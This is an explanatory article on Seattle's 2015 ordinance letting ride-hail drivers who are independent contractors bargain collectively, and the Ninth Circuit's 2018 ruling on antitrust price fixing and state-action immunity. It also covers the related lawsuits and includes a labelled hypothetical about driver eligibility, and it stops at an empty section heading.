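# Seattle's ride-hail driver bargaining ordinance and antitrust immunity for state-approved coordination in new technology markets

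## Antitrust law, the state exception and the Seattle dispute

*Chamber of Commerce v. City of Seattle* (2018) is a ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, on whether a city may let independent contractors bargain collectively over price. On December 14, 2015, the Seattle City Council enacted Ordinance 124968, which required Uber, Lyft and taxi dispatchers to negotiate pay and working conditions with a single representative of their drivers, who were independent contractors rather than employees. No other American city had passed such a law. The Chamber of Commerce, a national business association, sued on behalf of three members (Uber, Lyft and the dispatcher Eastside for Hire), and an Uber subsidiary, Rasier, joined the suit. They argued that the ordinance authorized price fixing in violation of federal antitrust law. Seattle answered that it was using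 powers granted by the State of Washington, and that federal antitrust law does not apply to restraints on competition imposed by a state. The trial judge agreed with the city. On May 11, 2018, a three-judge Ninth Circuit panel unanimously disagreed, because Washington had not clearly authorized this kind of bargaining and no state official supervised it.

The panel rejected Seattle's defense but did not rule that the ordinance was illegal, and it sent the antitrust claims back to the trial court. OnLabor, a blog on labor law, reported that the judges had not struck the ordinance down but that it now faced "an uphill battle".

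### Price fixing and the Sherman Act

The main federal antitrust statute is the Sherman Act of 1890. Its first section prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade or commerce". Read literally, the section would prohibit almost any business deal, since even a baker who promises all of tomorrow's bread to one café restrains trade slightly. Courts have therefore long read it as banning only unreasonable restraints, and they use two methods to identify them.

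Under the rule of reason, a court examines a practice in its circumstances and weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. For a per se violation, the court skips this inquiry, and the plaintiff wins by proving the agreement. The defendants cannot defend it by showing that the price was fair or that the industry was in trouble. Price fixing among competitors is the standard example. The Supreme Court's 1940 definition covers any combination formed for "raising, depressing, fixing, pegging, or stabilizing the price" of a commodity, so an agreement to keep prices down is also illegal.

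Title insurance is one example. Homebuyers commonly pay a company to search the property's ownership records. If each company sets its own fee, buyers can choose the cheapest. In the Supreme Court case *FTC v. Ticor Title Ins. Co.* (1992), the companies in four states had instead belonged to rating bureaus that set uniform fees for all their members. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares enforcement of antitrust law with the Justice Department, charged them with horizontal price fixing, meaning price fixing among competitors at the same level of a market. Unlike an ordinary cartel, the companies could argue in their defense that the states had licensed the bureaus and authorized them to set joint rates.

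The choice between the per se rule and the rule of reason also matters when a lawsuit challenges a law rather than a cartel. Federal law displaces conflicting state and local law, an effect called preemption. The Ninth Circuit explained that a court can find such a conflict on the face of a statute only if the statute requires or authorizes conduct that is a per se violation in every case, or puts irresistible pressure on private parties to commit one. Under the rule of reason, whether conduct is illegal depends on facts that a court cannot find in the statute's text.

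### Why a driver counts as a competing business

A union of employees also fixes the price of its members' labor. Employees may do this because the labor exemption, a set of federal statutes and court decisions, shields their collective action from antitrust liability, and because the National Labor Relations Act of 1935 gives them the right to bargain through representatives they choose. Both protections were designed for employees, so the status of other workers is unsettled.

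The 1935 Act did not mention independent contractors. In 1944 the Supreme Court held, in a case about newsboys, that workers could be "employees" under the Act even if the ordinary legal tests made them contractors, because the purposes of labor policy mattered more than the old definitions. In response, Congress amended the Act in 1947 to exclude "any individual having the status of an independent contractor". The House committee's report distinguished employees, who work for wages under direct supervision, from contractors, who take on a job for a price, decide how to do it, and, like any other firm, earn a profit from the difference between their receipts and their costs.

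The Ninth Circuit's account of the Seattle drivers fits this picture fairly well. Uber and Lyft drivers could accept or ignore any request, choose their own hours and run several apps at once. The companies deducted a percentage of each fare as a licensing fee and passed on the rest. Eastside's drivers paid it a weekly fee for dispatching, advertising and payment processing, and some owned their vehicles while others leased them. Two such drivers waiting on the same street compete for the same passenger, just as two plumbers in one town compete for the same job, and plumbers who agree on a minimum charge have fixed a price. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States and the Federal Trade Commission* (2017), filed in support of the Chamber, applied the same logic to drivers, arguing that contractors are horizontal competitors and "may not collude to set the price for their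 services".

Whether the drivers were contractors was disputed in other proceedings at the time, and this case did not settle it. The ordinance covered only drivers outside an employer-employee relationship and disclaimed any ruling on their status. The two federal agencies took no position on the question, and neither did the Chamber, which told the court it did not need to. If the drivers had been found to be employees, the ordinance would not have covered them, and they could have turned to the 1935 Act.

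The Chamber argued that Congress, by excluding contractors from federal bargaining law, had meant to forbid states and cities from giving them bargaining rights. The Ninth Circuit rejected this argument because Congress had also excluded farm workers and domestic workers, and states regulate the labor relations of both. The judges read the history of the 1947 amendment as showing that it only restored the ordinary meaning of "employee". Federal labor law therefore gave contractors no right to bargain but did not prevent local governments from granting one, though the Sherman Act was still an obstacle.

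### Raisins and the state exception

States often restrict competition. They license barbers, cap taxi numbers and grant electricity companies local monopolies. If the Sherman Act applied to all such restrictions, federal judges would be reviewing much of what state governments do. The Supreme Court addressed this problem in Parker v. Brown (1943), a case about California's raisin marketing program.

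Almost all the raisins eaten in the United States around 1940, and nearly half the world's crop, came from a single district in California. Prices were low, and a state law, the California Agricultural Prorate Act, allowed growers to ask for a program to hold supply off the market. The Supreme Court's *Parker v. Brown* (1943) describes the procedure. Ten growers could petition a state commission made up of the state's Director of Agriculture and eight members appointed by the governor. The commission could grant the petition after holding a public hearing and making findings about the economics of the crop. A committee chosen from growers' nominees, which could also include two packers, then drafted a program. After another hearing, the commission could approve the draft or change it. The program then needed the consent of 65 percent of the growers, owning at least 51 percent of the acreage.

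Under the 1940 program, a grower could sell only 30 percent of his standard raisins through ordinary channels, after paying $2.50 a ton for a certificate. Half the crop went into a "stabilization pool", which the committee generally could not sell below the prevailing market price. At least another 20 percent went into a "surplus pool", mostly for by-products. Selling outside the program was a crime. Growers were getting $45 a ton before the program took effect, and the price rose to $55 or more immediately afterward.

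Brown, a grower and packer who had already contracted to sell more than 760 tons of that year's crop, sued to stop the program. The federal government supported him, arguing that the program violated the Sherman Act. The Court assumed that it would have if the growers had organized it among themselves, but upheld it. The Act refers to "persons" and corporations and does not mention states, and its sponsor in Congress had said that it was aimed at "business combinations". The justices reasoned that, in a federal system, courts should not lightly suppose that Congress meant to take away a state's control over its own officers without saying so. California had "imposed the restraint as an act of government", which the Act did not prohibit. This rule is now called state-action immunity, or Parker immunity.

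Growers had proposed the raisin program, helped to draft it and voted to approve it, so it looked much like a state-approved cartel. The Supreme Court considered it decisive that the commission adopted the program and the state enforced it with criminal penalties; the growers' vote was only a condition that the legislature had attached. The Court added that a state cannot give immunity to people who violate the Sherman Act simply "by authorizing them to violate it, or by declaring that their action is lawful". But in *Parker* the Court gave no test for distinguishing a state's own regulation from a private cartel that has obtained the state's permission.

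### The two-part test

In *California Liquor Dealers v. Midcal Aluminum* (1980), the Supreme Court held that state-approved restraints on competition are immune from federal antitrust law only if the state clearly intends to allow them and actively supervises them. California law let wine producers set the prices at which dealers resold their wine. A wine distributor challenged this pricing system, and the Court denied the system immunity. The legislature had plainly meant to allow it, but no state official set the prices or reviewed whether they were reasonable.

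Clear articulation means that the restraint must be "clearly articulated and affirmatively expressed as state policy". Under later cases, a legislature can meet this test without stating that it wants less competition, as long as the loss of competition is the "inherent, logical, or ordinary result" of the power it delegated. Active supervision means that state officials must have, and actually use, the power to review what the private parties do and reject whatever departs from state policy. The raisin commission did something similar when it held hearings on the growers' draft and kept the right to amend it, but no state officials supervised the wine arrangement in this way.

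The Supreme Court gave its fullest explanation for requiring both a clear state policy and active state supervision in *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. Federal Trade Commission* (2015). A statute can express a clear policy but leave open how and how far to restrict the market, and those who decide may serve their own interests. North Carolina regulated dentistry through an eight-member board on which six members had to be practicing dentists. When people who were not dentists began whitening teeth at lower prices, dentists complained, mostly about the prices. The board then sent at least 47 cease-and-desist letters, many of them warning that unlicensed dentistry is a crime, and the cheaper competitors left the market. The state's dental statute did not mention teeth whitening. Although the board was formally a state agency, the Court denied it immunity because people active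 in the market controlled it and no state official outside the board had reviewed the campaign.

The same opinion lists a few fixed requirements for supervision. The supervisor must examine the substance of the decision, not just the procedure behind it, must be able to veto or change it, and must not compete in the market concerned. The supervisor must also reach its own decision, because an unused power of review is not enough. Otherwise, the Supreme Court said, the adequacy of supervision depends on the circumstances of each case, and supervision need not extend to the daily running of the body under review.

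### Cities

A city is a government, but it doesn't fit easily into this scheme because the Constitution divides sovereignty between the nation and the states and gives cities none of their own. The Supreme Court addressed what this means for cities' antitrust immunity in *Town of Hallie v. City of Eau Claire* (1985).

Eau Claire, Wisconsin, built a sewage treatment plant with the help of federal money. It was the only plant available to four neighboring townships, but the city refused to treat their sewage. The city would serve landowners there only if their area voted to be annexed and they also used the city's sewage collection and hauling services. The townships, which wanted to run their own sewage collection, sued under the Sherman Act and accused the city of using its monopoly on sewage treatment to gain a monopoly on collection and hauling.

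On the first test, Eau Claire, like any other body that is not itself a state, had to show that it acted under a state policy to displace competition. The Court found that policy in statutes that let cities set the boundaries of their sewage service and freed them from any duty to serve people beyond those boundaries. Refusals to serve were a foreseeable result, and the justices thought it unrealistic to expect a legislature to list every anticompetitive effect in advance. General powers of self-government do not supply such a policy. Three years earlier, the Court had refused immunity to Boulder, Colorado, for its regulation of cable television because the state constitution's grant of home rule was neutral on whether cable companies should compete.

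The Court dropped the second test, state supervision, for cities. It reasoned that supervision is evidence that an actor is carrying out state policy rather than enriching itself. Private firms pose a real danger of self-enrichment, but a city answers to voters, often has to act under open-meetings laws, and has little reason to join a private price-fixing scheme. A city may well favor its own residents over the rest of the state, but the need for clear state authorization already guards against that. A city with such authorization can therefore normally act without state supervision. A footnote made an exception for cases in which a private party does the regulating, and Seattle and the Chamber would later read that exception in opposite ways.

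### A "disfavored" immunity

Since its 1992 title insurance case, the Supreme Court has repeatedly called state-action immunity "disfavored, much as are repeals by implication". A repeal by implication occurs when a new law silently cancels an old one, and judges rarely find one without clear evidence. Congress made competition national policy, and the text of the Sherman Act does not mention the immunity. The *Dental Examiners* opinion calls antitrust law "a central safeguard for the Nation's free market structures" and adds that if a state wants its citizens to pay more for something, its officials should have to take public responsibility for that choice, which a loose immunity would let them leave to the people who collect the money.

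The immunity exists to protect the states' freedom to govern. The Supreme Court reasoned in *Ticor*, in a passage the Ninth Circuit relied on, that a broad immunity could be worse for the states than a narrow one. If any regulation of an industry were enough to shelter private restraints within it, a legislature that passed a modest licensing law might also legalize a cartel it never intended to approve.

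## How driver bargaining was to work, and the lawsuits that stopped it

### Why the council acted

By 2015 Seattle had begun phasing in a $15 minimum wage and had adopted rules on paid sick leave and wage theft, but none of these covered independent contractors. In the Seattle City Council's (2015) press release on the day of the vote, the bill's co-sponsor Mike O'Brien said that the council had heard from drivers "making sub-minimum wage" and that companies like Uber had ignored them. Earnings figures were scarce because Uber released little data on its drivers' hours or pay, as the Seattle newspaper The Stranger complained. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Seattle becomes first U.S. city to let Uber drivers unionize*, Uber had about 10,000 drivers in the city. An organizer from the local Teamsters union told the paper that drivers had no say in rate changes and that the companies could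 cut them off at will.

State statutes let Seattle regulate taxis and hired cars to ensure safe and reliable service, so the Seattle City Council argued mostly from safety and reliability. In a draft bill, *An Ordinance relating to taxicab, transportation network company, and for-hire vehicle drivers* (2015), the council found that companies set the terms of drivers' contracts, and that sudden changes to those terms had caused driver unrest and disrupted service around the country. It also found that collective bargaining in other industries had led to job training, predictable schedules and better communication about safety. The draft included no figures on accidents or missed rides in Seattle, so the council relied largely on analogy with other industries to link drivers' pay to passengers' safety.

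The council passed the ordinance on December 14, 2015, by eight votes to none. Mayor Ed Murray supported the right of workers to unionize but worried about the unknown cost of running the scheme. He declined to sign the ordinance, but it became law anyway.

Lyft objected that the ordinance threatened drivers' privacy, would raise costs for passengers and the city, and conflicted with federal law. Uber ran a campaign warning drivers that a union contract could limit when they worked. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Complaint*, filed in federal court in March 2017, alleged price-fixing and also warned that if Seattle could regulate bargaining, some 40,000 other local governments could write their own rules. The same objection could be made to much local taxi regulation, but differing rules mattered more to companies that ran a single app nationwide than to a local dispatcher.

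### From approval to a contract

The ordinance put the city's Director of Finance and Administrative Services in charge of the process, which ran from a "commencement date". A second ordinance set the first commencement date as January 17, 2017, according to the City of Seattle's *For-Hire Driver Collective Bargaining*.

An organization that wanted to represent drivers had 30 days from that date to apply, and the Director had 14 days to answer. The City of Seattle's *For-Hire Driver Representation and Collective Bargaining* (2017), a guide for drivers, explained that any nonprofit could apply, not just a labor union, if its bylaws gave drivers a democratic say in running it. An approved organization could not yet speak for any drivers. It had 14 days after approval to notify a driver coordinator, the ordinance's term for a company such as Uber, Lyft or a taxi dispatcher, that it wanted to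 represent that company's drivers.

If the company had worked with 50 or more drivers in the 30 days before the commencement date, it had to give the organization the names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses of its "qualifying drivers" within 75 days of that date. The organization could use the list only to ask drivers for their support. It had 120 days to collect signed statements of interest, and the Director had another 30 days to check them. If a majority of the company's qualifying drivers had signed, the Director certified the organization as their exclusive driver representative. If two organizations each had a majority, the Director certified the one with more statements.

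The process involved no ballot, though news reports often called it a vote. An organization needed the support of a majority of all drivers on the list, so ignoring the organizers' letters had the same effect as opposing them. Each company's drivers decided separately, so a majority at Eastside would not have bound drivers at Uber. After a failed drive, an organization could ask for a new commencement date, but no company had to go through the process more than once in 12 months.

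Certification gave the organization authority to bargain for every driver at the company, including those who had refused to sign. The company had to negotiate with it in good faith over vehicle equipment, safe driving, criminal background checks, minimum hours, working conditions and the rules for disciplining or removing drivers. It also had to negotiate what it paid drivers and what it charged or withheld from them. The ordinance also allowed the two sides to agree on compulsory membership. In *Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Declaratory Judgment, and Damages* (Clark, Dunlap and colleagues, 2017), eleven drivers who opposed the law objected that such a clause could make every driver join the organization within 14 days of starting work.

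No agreement took effect until the Director approved it. According to the Ninth Circuit, the Director had to ensure that "the substance of the agreement" promoted safe, reliable and economical transportation. He could hold public hearings and gather evidence beyond what the parties submitted. If he rejected an agreement, he returned it with written reasons and could add recommendations. He could also withdraw his approval while an agreement was in effect if it no longer complied with the ordinance or no longer served the city's policy goals.

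If the two sides did not agree within 90 days of certification, either could demand interest arbitration, in which an outsider writes the terms of a new contract instead of interpreting an existing one. The draft bill required the arbitrator to consider drivers' expenses, how the company and driver split fare revenue, and the earnings of other drivers in Seattle and similar cities. An agreement proposed by an arbitrator could last no more than two years and, like any other agreement, needed the Director's approval.

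A company therefore could not avoid a contract by refusing to agree. Under federal law, by contrast, an employer must bargain in good faith with its employees' union but may refuse to agree. Companies that would not disclose their driver lists or negotiate faced civil penalties, which the draft bill set at up to $10,000 a day.

### Who counted as a driver

An organization needed support from a majority of the drivers on the list, so it mattered who was listed. The draft bill would have counted only drivers with at least 150 trips for a company in the previous 30 days. The final ordinance let the Director decide which drivers counted. Uber wanted to include every driver, and its regional manager told the radio station KUOW that anything narrower would leave thousands of part-time drivers without a voice. Teamsters Local 117, the union that hoped to represent the drivers, wanted full-time drivers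 to have more weight. According to Seattle Weekly's *The City Has Released Labor Rules for Uber, and Nobody Is Happy*, both sides expected occasional drivers to be warier of a union.

The Director set two conditions for qualifying drivers in the City of Seattle's *Rule FHDR-1, Qualifying Driver and Lists of Qualifying Drivers*. A driver must have joined the company at least 90 days before the commencement date, and must have made at least 52 trips for it, starting or ending in Seattle, in any three-month period of the preceding year. The Director reasoned that such drivers had enough of a stake in the company's service, and knew enough about it, to affect its safety and reliability. SCC Insight, a news site covering the city council, called the 52-trip threshold "a pretty low bar" in *City proposes Uber driver unionization rules* (2016). The threshold averages four trips a week, and a full-time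 driver could make 52 trips in less than a week. Uber said that more than half of its Seattle drivers used the app for less than 12 hours a week.

Suppose a hypothetical company, Harbor Rides, has 3,000 drivers in Seattle. Of these, 600 drive full time, 1,000 drive part time but often enough to pass the 52-trip test, and 1,400 drive rarely or have just joined. A union persuades 80 percent of the full-time drivers (480), 40 percent of the regular part-timers (400) and 10 percent of the rest (140) to sign.

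| Who counts | Drivers on the list | Signatures needed | Signatures obtained | Certified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every driver (Uber's preference) | 3,000 | 1,501 | 1,020 | No |
| 52 trips in three months (the final rule) | 1,600 | 801 | 880 | Yes |
| 150 trips in 30 days (the draft bill) | 600 | 301 | 480 | Yes |

Drivers' opinions are the same in every row. Under the final rule, the 880 signatures come from 29 percent of the company's drivers, and the resulting contract covers all 3,000. The regular part-timers, whose views would not have counted under the draft rule, decide the outcome. If only 30 percent of them had signed instead of 40, the union would have had 780 signatures and lost.

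Under the actual calendar, Harbor Rides' list would have been due on April 3, 2017. The union would have had until August 1 to submit its signatures, and the Director until August 31 to certify the union. If the union and the Director had each used all their time, either Harbor Rides or the union could have called for an arbitrator starting in late November.

Suppose a company called Harbor Rides keeps 25 percent of each fare, so a driver gets $15 from a $20 ride. The union asks the company to cut its share to 18 percent, the company refuses, and the union goes to arbitration. The arbitrator proposes 20 percent for two years, which would raise the driver's pay for that ride to $16. The Director holds a hearing and must decide whether the change serves safe, reliable and economical transportation. If he approves it, no Harbor Rides driver can negotiate a different company share. The companies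 considered this price fixing by competing businesses.

The rule's drafters may not have expected its fixed cut-off date to exclude so many drivers. Anyone who joined a company after October 19, 2016 did not count, however long the process took. By late August 2017, a group of drivers opposed to the union said that more than half of Seattle's active drivers had started after that date, according to Seattle Weekly's *As Rideshare Union Vote Gets Delayed, the Portion Of Drivers Who Get* (2017). One of them had given about 3,000 rides in ten months and still had no say. The lawsuits against the ordinance were shrinking the electorate, which probably helped the union because the longest-serving drivers were its most likely supporters. The Teamsters said they had planned to request a new commencement date, partly to get a more accurate list, but had put this off because of the litigation.

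### The Chamber's two suits

The ordinance took effect on January 22, 2016, and the Chamber sued on March 3. In August a federal judge dismissed the case as unripe, or premature. Federal courts decide only disputes in which harm has happened or is imminent, and no organization had yet applied to represent drivers.

In January 2017, Uber asked a state court in King County to review how the city had made its rules, including the one on who could take part. The judge ruled for the city in March, and Uber appealed.

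On March 3, 2017, the Director approved the only applicant, Teamsters Local 117. Four days later the union notified Uber, Lyft, Eastside and nine other companies that it wanted to represent their drivers. The Chamber filed its second suit on March 9, asking the court to act before the lists were due on April 3. Besides its federal antitrust and labor claims, the Chamber argued that the ordinance exceeded the city's powers under state law and violated the state's consumer protection and public records acts. It did not pursue those state-law arguments on appeal.

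On April 4 the trial judge, Robert Lasnik, ordered a halt to the disclosures. A plaintiff seeking a preliminary injunction, a court order that holds things in place until the case is decided, usually has to show that it will probably win. In the Ninth Circuit it can instead raise "serious questions" about the law if it would lose much more without the injunction than its opponent would lose with it. In *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunctive Relief*, Lasnik (2017) found serious questions about both tests for state-action immunity. He reasoned that the lists would reveal each company's most active drivers, that the competitive damage from releasing them would be irreversible, and that disclosure was the first step in a process threatening the companies' business model. The only harm the city had claimed was delay. Lasnik cautioned against reading the order as "a harbinger" of the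 final result.

The city appealed. In *Opening Brief of Defendants-Appellants City of Seattle et al*, its lawyers, Holmes, Narver and colleagues (2017), argued that no company would have to bargain unless a majority of its active drivers first asked for a representative, and that the supposed injury depended on someone illegally passing a list to a competitor. That fairly answers the fear of leaks, but it does not fully address the judge's other concern, about where the process led.

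On August 1, before the appeals court ruled on the injunction, Lasnik (2017), in *Order Granting Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, decided the main question in the city's favor, concluding that state-action immunity protected the ordinance, and dismissed the second suit. He held that the suit was not premature, because a specific union had now approached specific companies and their disclosures would start a five-month process of collecting signatures and certifying a representative. He kept the injunction in place while he considered a separate suit by drivers.

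The judge dismissed that suit too, on August 24, and lifted the injunction. The Chamber asked for a new injunction during its appeal. He refused, explaining in the *Order Denying Motion for Injunction Pending Appeal* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2017) that he had issued the April order in haste, on a novel and complex question, and that closer study had shown the antitrust claim to lack merit. The balance of harm had also shifted, because in April he had expected a delay of a few months, whereas an injunction pending appeal would probably block the ordinance for more than a year.

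The city could enforce the ordinance for only a few days. On August 28 the Chamber made an emergency request to the Ninth Circuit to stop enforcement, and the court did so temporarily that week. On September 6 the city dropped its own appeal of the April injunction, and on September 8 the court barred enforcement for the rest of the Chamber's appeal. A three-judge panel heard that appeal on February 5, 2018. On May 11 it reversed Lasnik's ruling on immunity but upheld his rejection of the federal labor-law claims.

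### The drivers' own suit

The drivers' suit, *Clark v. City of Seattle*, began on March 10, 2017, the day after the Chamber's second suit. The eleven plaintiffs drove for Uber, and some for Lyft as well. They did not want to be represented by Local 117 or bound by any contract it might sign. Two of them, Dan Clark and Tami Dunlap, had made too few trips in Seattle to count as qualifying drivers, so a contract could have bound them without their having any say in who negotiated it. Lawyers from the National Right to Work Legal Defense Foundation and the Freedom Foundation, two groups that oppose compulsory unionism, represented the drivers.

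These drivers objected to being forced into what the Chamber had called a cartel. Three of their five claims rested on the National Labor Relations Act. The first relied on a section that forbids a union and an employer to agree that the employer will stop doing business with someone else. The drivers said a compulsory membership clause would do that to drivers who refused to join. The second relied on a section that forbids unions to coerce self-employed people into joining. The third was that federal labor law left no room for the city to regulate these matters. The drivers also argued that an unwanted representative would violate their First Amendment rights of speech and association, and that the contact lists would violate a federal privacy law covering motor vehicle records.

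In *Order Granting Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2017), Judge Lasnik of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington rejected the labor claims for several reasons. The ordinance allowed a compulsory membership clause but did not require one. Before any driver could lose work over the clause, the union would have to win a majority, negotiate the clause and get the Director's approval. The federal provisions apply to organizations in which employees take part, and the parties agreed that these drivers were not employees.

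Lasnik rejected the First Amendment claim on its merits, relying on a 1984 Supreme Court decision about college teachers in Minnesota. Minnesota law let a majority of teachers choose one representative to deal with the employer for everyone. The Supreme Court found no violation, since teachers who disagreed could still speak out and form their own groups. Lasnik reasoned that the same was true of the drivers, because certifying a representative would not make them join it, pay it or keep quiet about it. If a contract later required fees, they could sue then.

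In April, Lasnik thought the privacy claim also raised serious questions, when the city's rules still required companies to hand over drivers' state license numbers. The city then dropped that requirement and asked only for the permit numbers that it and King County issued to for-hire drivers. The federal privacy law protects information from state motor vehicle departments, so it no longer applied.

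The drivers appealed and lost again on August 9, 2018, before the same three judges who had ruled for the Chamber three months earlier. In *Clark v. City of Seattle*, Judge Smith (2018) held for the panel that the labor and First Amendment claims were unripe because no organization had won certification at any company and none was about to sign a contract. The drivers predicted a "coercive campaign" by the union but offered no facts about it. For-hire drivers already had to hold city business licenses, and much of the information on the lists was available in a public online database. The drivers had dropped their claim under the privacy statute by leaving it out of their opening brief.

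The Chamber's second suit had met the requirement that the drivers' suit failed, because the ordinance imposed an immediate duty on companies, with a deadline and penalties. It imposed no duty on drivers, whose position would change only if a majority of their colleagues signed. The appeals court therefore never decided whether a city may give independent contractors a representative they do not want, and Lasnik's First Amendment ruling remained the decision of a single trial judge.

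## Why bargaining by contractors counted as price fixing

The Chamber claimed that Seattle violated the Sherman Act by enacting and enforcing the ordinance, and that the Act preempted the ordinance. The preemption claim dominated the appeal. It depended on treating drivers who bargain together over pay as competitors fixing a price, but neither Judge Lasnik nor the Ninth Circuit panel decided whether bargaining of this kind was price fixing.

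### When antitrust law displaces a local law

The companies sued before anyone had negotiated a contract under the ordinance, so the judges had only its text to compare with the Sherman Act. The test for that comparison comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Rice v. Norman Williams Company* (1982). In that case, a California statute barred licensed importers from buying a brand of spirits unless the brand's owner had designated them as its importers. The challengers argued that the statute conflicted with the Sherman Act because an owner could use it to shut out dealers it did not want.

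The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the statute on its face because a court may condemn a statute "in the abstract" only if the conduct it covers is illegal in every case, a rule the Ninth Circuit later repeated. A brand owner that limits its importers reduces competition among sellers of that brand, but it may help the brand compete with others. Courts judge such limits case by case under the rule of reason, so the justices could not condemn them all in advance.

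If drivers' bargaining over pay was a per se violation, Seattle's ordinance conflicted with federal law whatever its effect on fares, earnings or waiting times, and only an immunity or exemption could save it. If the rule of reason applied, the challenge to the ordinance's text failed, and the companies would have had to wait for an actual contract and prove that it did more harm than good.

### What both courts assumed

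Lasnik assumed, without deciding, that independent businesses commit a per se violation when they agree on the prices they will accept for their services. Seattle had not disputed this in its motion to dismiss. It argued that state-action immunity protected the ordinance even if the Chamber was right about price fixing. This was a sensible tactic because immunity would end the antitrust case before either side had gathered evidence.

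The tactic worked in the trial court but hurt the city on appeal. Seattle asked the Ninth Circuit to presume, as courts often do, that Congress had not meant to displace local law. The court refused because the city had not disputed in the trial court that the ordinance authorized a per se violation, so only the city's defense was still at issue. The panel accepted the Chamber's premise "without reaching the merits" and left both sides free to argue, back in the trial court, whether the per se rule or the rule of reason applied.

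Seattle had already argued in a footnote to its *Defendants-Appellees' Answering Brief* (2017) that antitrust law could not displace the parts of the ordinance covering matters such as safety. Drivers and companies would bargain over those matters too, and doing so was not price fixing. If the city had won only on that point, drivers would have had a bargaining law that did not cover pay.

On pay, Seattle planned to rely on a 1979 Supreme Court decision about Broadcast Music, Inc., which sold broadcasters the right to play every song in its catalog for one fee. Thousands of competing composers were therefore literally selling at a common price. The justices declined to apply the per se rule, partly because courts had little experience with the practice. Seattle meant to argue that courts also had little experience with ride-hail companies and their drivers.

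That comparison has a weakness, because the Supreme Court also stressed that a license to a whole catalog was a different product from a license to one song, and no composer could offer it alone. Drivers would have sold the same rides under collective bargaining as they did before. Seattle might have done better to argue that bargaining would eliminate little competition. Each company wrote its own standard contract and changed the terms when it liked, so drivers on the same app had little chance to compete by offering the company a better deal.

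### Unilateral and hybrid restraints

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade, and a city that orders a price has not agreed with anyone. The U.S. Supreme Court relied on this point in *Fisher v. City of Berkeley* (1986). Voters in Berkeley, California, had adopted rent ceilings, which landlords challenged as price fixing. The Court upheld the ordinance because the city had imposed the ceilings on the landlords, who had not agreed on them with the city or with each other.

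The Ninth Circuit treats a restraint as unilateral, like Berkeley's, if its effect on competition is complete as soon as the government enacts it. It treats a restraint as hybrid if the law "leaves a gap in the restraint of trade for private parties to fill".

If Seattle had ordered every company to keep no more than 20 percent of a fare, the restraint would have been unilateral, since the companies could only have obeyed. The actual ordinance left the union and the company to choose the percentage. Similarly, the California wine law in *Midcal* made dealers follow resale prices that the producers picked. In 2008 the Ninth Circuit took the same view of Washington rules that let beer and wine suppliers choose their prices but made them post those prices and hold them for a month.

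A unilateral restraint needs no immunity because it involves no private agreement for section 1 to prohibit. Seattle argued that its ordinance was unilateral. The city wrote that a union and a company could only propose terms, which had no effect until the Director made findings and approved them. The Supreme Court had called Berkeley's rent ordinance unilateral, although private parties could also trigger its enforcement. The city also cited a 2011 Ninth Circuit decision that treated a Washington ban on new hospital facilities as unilateral even though existing hospitals could use it to keep rivals out.

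The Ninth Circuit answered in a footnote that the restraint depended on private discretion, because the drivers' representative and the company would agree on prices before submitting them for review. The ordinance's text makes this hard to dispute, since it gave the Director no power to substitute a different price. Seattle's theory would also have left almost no role for the active-supervision test, because any private price that an official approved would count as the government's own act.

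The panel's footnote covered negotiated agreements and did not mention arbitration. If an arbitrator had written the contract over one side's objections, the company and the drivers would not have agreed on a price, so the charge of conspiracy would have been harder to make. The restraint would probably still have been hybrid, because someone other than the city would have set the price.

Seattle also relied on *Fisher* to oppose the Chamber's other claim. The complaint accused the city of enacting the ordinance, writing rules for it and approving the Teamsters' application. The city argued that none of these acts was an agreement with a private party. The panel did not rule on that argument because Lasnik had dismissed the claim on immunity alone.

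### Bargaining or a cartel

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce considered the price-fixing point beyond argument. In its *Appellees' Response Brief* (2017), filed in the city's earlier appeal over the injunction, it said that contractors who jointly set prices are a cartel, and that collective bargaining by a cartel is a price-fixing conspiracy. In its complaint, it predicted higher costs for the companies, and higher fares and worse service for passengers.

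Charlotte Garden of Seattle University represented the labor law professors, one of several groups of professors that filed briefs in the case. In her own essay, *The Seattle Solution*, she argued that driver bargaining lacked the feature that makes private regulation dangerous. The dentists on North Carolina's board could drive out cheaper competitors by their own decision, but drivers could not set any term without the agreement of a large company with opposing interests. Bargaining gave drivers "countervailing power", meaning enough combined strength to offset the company's.

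Garden also doubted that passengers would suffer. The ordinance did not require companies to bargain over the number of drivers, and the Director could reject a cap that made rides scarce. Better pay would probably attract new drivers and keep existing ones driving longer.

Economists have a standard argument to the same effect. A company that dominates the market for some kind of work can hold pay down, and it then attracts fewer workers than it would in a competitive market. Raising pay can therefore increase the number of people working. No court examined the facts that would show whether this was true of Seattle. Many drivers ran several apps at once, which suggests that no single company had complete control over them. If a company raised fares to cover higher pay, some passengers would stop riding, and drivers would spend more time waiting. Evidence on these questions would matter only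 if a court applied the rule of reason.

Some scholars object to the premise of the lawsuit. Garden compared the Chamber's claim to the way courts treated workers' collective action before Congress created the labor exemption. She cited others who argue more broadly that the exemption should cover workers who act together even if they are contractors, or else that courts should read section 1 more narrowly. One of them is Sanjukta Paul, a legal scholar who represented a group of law and business professors in the case.

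A 1990 Supreme Court decision, *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association*, conflicts with the idea that a buyer's bargaining power excuses joint pricing by sellers. In Washington, D.C., private lawyers who defended poor criminal defendants earned $30 an hour in court and $20 an hour for other work. In 1983 a group of them stopped taking new cases until the city raised the fees, and within about two weeks it agreed to $35. The lawyers worked for themselves, their pay was low for the profession, and they faced a single powerful buyer that paid them all the same rate. The Court accepted that their cause may have been worthwhile but still found a per se violation, because competitors had agreed to withhold their services until the price went up.

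The decision also weakens the argument that Seattle's drivers had little price competition to lose, since the lawyers had even less. The lawyers, however, staged a boycott that no statute authorized, while Seattle's ordinance authorized bargaining and sent failed talks to arbitration. But a statute's permission matters mainly for immunity. Once a court sets immunity aside, it must ask under *Rice* how antitrust law treats the conduct that the statute authorizes, and the trial lawyers' case is a strong precedent for the Chamber on that question.

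### The labor exemption

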